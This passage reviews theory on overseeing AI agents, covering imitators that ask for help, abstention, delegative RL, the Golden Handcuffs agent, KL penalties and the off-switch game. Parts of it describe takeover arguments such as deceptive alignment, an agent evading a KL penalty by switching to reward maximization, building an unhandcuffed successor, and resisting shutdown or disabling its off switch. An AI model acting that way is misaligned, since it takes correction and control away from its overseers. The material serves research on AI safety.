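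Nor does the theorem count against constant supervision. If a single number between 0 and 1 describes each case, an imitator that asks once in each of T/100 equal cells and reuses the answer there asks about at most 1 percent of cases. Its total loss is at most 100·L at every horizon. With L = 0.001, that adds at most 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. (With two or more numbers per case, this method would eventually have to ask about nearly every case to keep the loss from growing.)

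Given the impossibility results, a developer who promises that an AI will be safe and will rarely ask its overseer questions must be assuming some restriction on the overseer, the cases or the harm from mistakes. The developer should be able to name that restriction.

### Supervision, narrower tasks and abstention

The simplest alternative is for the overseer to supervise permanently instead of answering only rare questions. This takes more of the overseer's time as the number of systems grows. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* describes a 2018 scheme meant to reduce this labor, in which a human blocks catastrophic actions until an AI trained on those interventions can take over. But that AI is itself an imitator, so the same four premises apply to it.

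A narrower task makes the overseer's rule easier to learn. If the imitator handles only routine invoices that one number can describe, and a fixed rule sends everything else to the officer, it needs far fewer questions under Plaut and colleagues' bounds than it would with ten numbers per case. However, the officer has to handle the remaining cases. Leaving out features helps only if the officer ignores them, since otherwise the officer's rule is no longer in the class.

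When no overseer is available, a system can decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that has a ready-made policy and decides in each case whether to follow it or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the agent sees the result only if it acts. The policy works well in one familiar case, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that case.

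An agent in this model needs some caution. If the average distance from the familiar case is infinite, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. But if every case is extremely far away, no agent can learn anything safely, and Liaw and Plaut prove that sublinear regret is then impossible.

Their algorithm abstains whenever a case is more than ln T from the familiar one. It divides the remaining region into small cells and acts in each cell until the results show that doing so is harmful. For independent cases from any fixed distribution, its regret is sublinear. But with one feature and a million cases, the main term of the regret bound is about 1.9 million, ignoring constants, while an agent that always abstained would lose at most a million. The bound is better than always abstaining only after about 25 million cases.

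The agent also has to incur some losses while it learns. With a million cases, its trusted region extends about 14 units from the familiar case, so one bad action can cause a loss of up to about 14·L. Abstaining has to be safe too. This holds for paying an invoice, which can wait a day, but not for driving on a motorway, where decisions can't be put off.

### Overseers who only have to be safe

Another option is to stop copying the overseer. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the agent sees its rewards and tries to maximize them. It needs the overseer only to keep it out of *traps*, mistakes that permanently reduce the reward it can get. The overseer must never enter a trap and must take the best long-term action with a probability above some small number ε. Kosoy calls such an overseer *ε-sane*.

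The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the overseer's behavior. It then works as follows:

1. At regular intervals, it draws a hypothesis at random, favoring the more probable ones, and adopts the best policy under that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the overseer might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, it acts. If not, it lets the overseer act.
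3. It updates the probabilities after every observation and drops any hypothesis that falls below a threshold.

Suppose that paying invoices early earns a discount but might breach a loan agreement and ruin the company. The agent starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, early payment is harmless and the officer pays early one time in ten. Under the second, early payment is ruinous and the officer never does it. The agent hands such invoices to the officer. If the officer pays even one early, the second hypothesis is ruled out, and the agent can pay every invoice early from then on. It then does better than the officer, which a perfect imitator could not do. If the officer handles 44 invoices without paying any early, the probability of the first hypothesis falls below 1 percent. With a threshold of 1 percent, the agent drops that hypothesis and stops asking the officer.

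For an agent that plans about H steps ahead, regret against the best possible policy is of order H^(3/4), and the overseer has to act about H^(1/4) times. When H is a million, H^(3/4) is about 31,600 and H^(1/4) is about 32. But the bounds contain other large factors. With ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, the bound on the average shortfall falls to 10 percent only when H is at least 276 billion, ignoring constants.

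Kosoy's proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, situations and actions. An earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, also allows "corrupt" situations, where neither the overseer nor the reward is reliable, provided the overseer avoids entering them. The post describes this as still unrealistic for humans. Its result requires an overseer who can already avoid every catastrophe, so it does not apply to an AI whose job is to prevent catastrophes that people cannot.

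#### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen, in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, do not use the finite list. Their agent considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers it possible to receive −L, where L is a large number. After long experience of ordinary rewards, it therefore expects that anything new could bring a much larger loss than gain.

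Two triggers hand control to a mentor, their word for the overseer:

- *The safety trigger.* If the agent's estimate of its future reward falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action.
- *The random trigger.* At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for a while, so that the agent can learn what the mentors achieve.

The safety trigger fires only a limited number of times on average, however long the agent runs. The random trigger matters more at first. After a million steps, an agent that looks about 100 steps ahead has a 1 percent chance per step of a mentor taking over, for about 230 steps each time. Mentors are still in control about 70 percent of the time at that point. This falls to 26 percent after a billion steps and 4 percent after a trillion.

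Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor. For any ε above zero, the number of steps at which its prospects are noticeably worse than the best mentor's grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε).

The safety result covers *simple unprecedented events*, which are events that have never happened before and that a short program can recognize. If L is large enough, the agent never causes such an event before a mentor does. Suppose nobody has yet sent money abroad. The agent considers a program that fits all its experience so far but gives a reward of −L forever once money goes abroad. If this program has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and L is 10,000, the expected reward after a foreign payment is at most about −9. The agent therefore avoids making one, and if one happens anyway, a mentor takes over.

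This protection slows learning. Covering an event that takes K bits to describe requires L to be at least about 2^K, and the bound on the agent's shortfall grows with L². With one mentor, a 100-bit event and a 100-bit environment, that bound becomes informative only after about 10^188 steps. The protection does not cover catastrophes that have no short description.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge further limits. No computer can run the agent exactly. The agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, so it may be unable to do anything that requires more skill than its mentors have. The mentors must never cause the catastrophe, even in situations that other policies created. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor might be unable to stop it.

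### Staying close to a human policy

Language model developers also try to keep a reward-seeking system close to human behavior. They train a base model to predict human text, then train it further for reward while penalizing departures from the base model, usually measured by KL divergence. If the base model would produce a sequence of actions with probability 1 in 22,000, an agent that always chose that sequence would have a KL divergence from the base model of about 10 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

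Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can fail if the base model is a Bayesian imitator. When something simple happens for the first time, the imitator cannot rule out that the human would respond by switching to a simple new behavior, such as maximizing the reward. If it gives that switch a probability of one in a billion, an agent that switches incurs a penalty of about 21 nats once and can then continue the new behavior with almost no further penalty. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

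In the experiment, an agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation and earned reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The language model Mixtral was the base model and also wrote the student's lines. With a budget of 20 nats per conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a neutral score of 0.5 each time. GPT-3.5 judged the base model's teacher to be better in 89 percent of comparisons. The experiment shows that an agent can push an imitator into simple, inhuman behavior with a small budget. It does not show that reward-maximizing behavior is usually simple, which the theoretical argument also depends on.

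Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's cautious imitator. As long as the true policy is in its top set, that imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human would, so an agent that stays within 20 nats of the imitator also stays within 20 nats of the human. However, the agent must sometimes ask for help, and nobody yet knows how to approximate the cautious imitator with large neural networks. The constraint also limits how far the agent can surpass people.

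### The dispute over whether imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation. They then answer six arguments to the contrary:

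| Argument | How imitation might go wrong | Cohen and Hutter's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention director (Yudkowsky) | Good prediction requires a part that decides what to think about, and this part seeks resources to predict better | It has only ever seen its choices affect the computation, so it has no reason to model their effects on the world |
| Cartesian demon (Christiano) | The imitator suspects that distant intelligent beings produced its data and copies the errors they plant | The same data has a simpler explanation without those beings |
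| Simplicity of optimality (Krueger) | "Achieve X optimally" is simpler than "achieve X as a human would" | Human data contains no world takeovers, so the two are easy to tell apart |
| Character destiny (Branwen) | The imitator continues a story about an AI that takes over | Human authors cannot write plans that would really work |
| Rational subroutine (Yudkowsky) | Imitating human planning requires a planner, which pursues its own ends | The planner produces a plan, but nothing carries it out |
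| Deceptive alignment (Hubinger and colleagues) | A hidden agent imitates well in training and pursues its own goal later | Training would wear the hidden agent away, since a fixed "yes" could do its job |

Some of these answers are stronger than others. Cohen and Hutter say their reply on deceptive alignment is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. The reply to Krueger is convincing for an ideal predictor, which would reject a takeover hypothesis as soon as the data contradicted it. But a neural network might learn to plan in general before it learns how people limit their plans, and it could be dangerous in between.

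Cohen and Hutter's argument does not apply to language models that developers have trained further for reward, because an agent trained for reward can seek out inhuman actions that a pure imitator would rarely take.

Other critics grant that imitation is safe but doubt that it is useful enough. Byrnes objected that a pure imitator cannot keep learning as people do. Another objection is that an accurate copy of a person may be harder to build than a dangerous reward-seeking system, and may therefore arrive too late. One reply is that a system able to take over would also need a good model of how people think strategically. That reduces the difference in difficulty, but a safe imitator would also have to reproduce human values, which the dangerous system would not need to share. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict advanced agents that plan over the long term and to treat imitators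 more leniently.

### The off-switch game

The imitators in the theorems ask for help because their algorithms require it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an AI that tries to serve a human would choose to defer. The AI does not know how much an action is worth to the human, and it can take the action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

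*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant considers booking a hotel for Alice, and the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice accepts 60 percent of the time, with an average value of 30, so asking is worth 18 on average. A perfectly rational Alice refuses only when the hotel would be bad for her, so the assistant can never lose by asking.

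The advantage of asking shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. If the value lies between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5. The assistant may also sometimes mistake a yes for a no, or the reverse. In the first case, asking remains better unless this happens more than 31 percent of the time. In the second, the threshold is only 1.2 percent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for an AI whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring is

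$$\Delta=\sigma^{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here U is the action's value, π(U) is the probability that the human allows it, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the human overrules the AI's best guess. Deference is worthwhile when the AI is uncertain and the human's decisions depend strongly on the action's value. An AI that is certain defers only to a perfectly rational human. Not deferring can be reasonable, since a self-driving car should not let a toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that uncertainty is necessary for deference when the human is not fully rational.

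Critics object that an AI that keeps learning will become certain of the human's preferences and stop deferring. This does little harm if it has learned those preferences correctly, but if its model of the human is wrong, it will treat a justified refusal as a mistake and override it. An AI that foresees its future certainty might even resist shutdown now in order to act on it later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that an AI with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide alone. Making the AI permanently more uncertain is not an easy fix, because an AI that is too unsure of people's preferences is of little use to them.

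Neth adds that an AI may not value the information it would get by asking. The proof that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic AI should expect to make errors when it updates.

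An imitator whose algorithm requires it to ask doesn't weigh such incentives, but it can still stop asking for the wrong reason. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator stops asking once a single policy remains in its top set, even if that policy is wrong. Plaut and colleagues' distance check does not depend on confidence, so even after years of agreement with the officer, their imitator would still ask before approving a payment unlike any the officer had approved.
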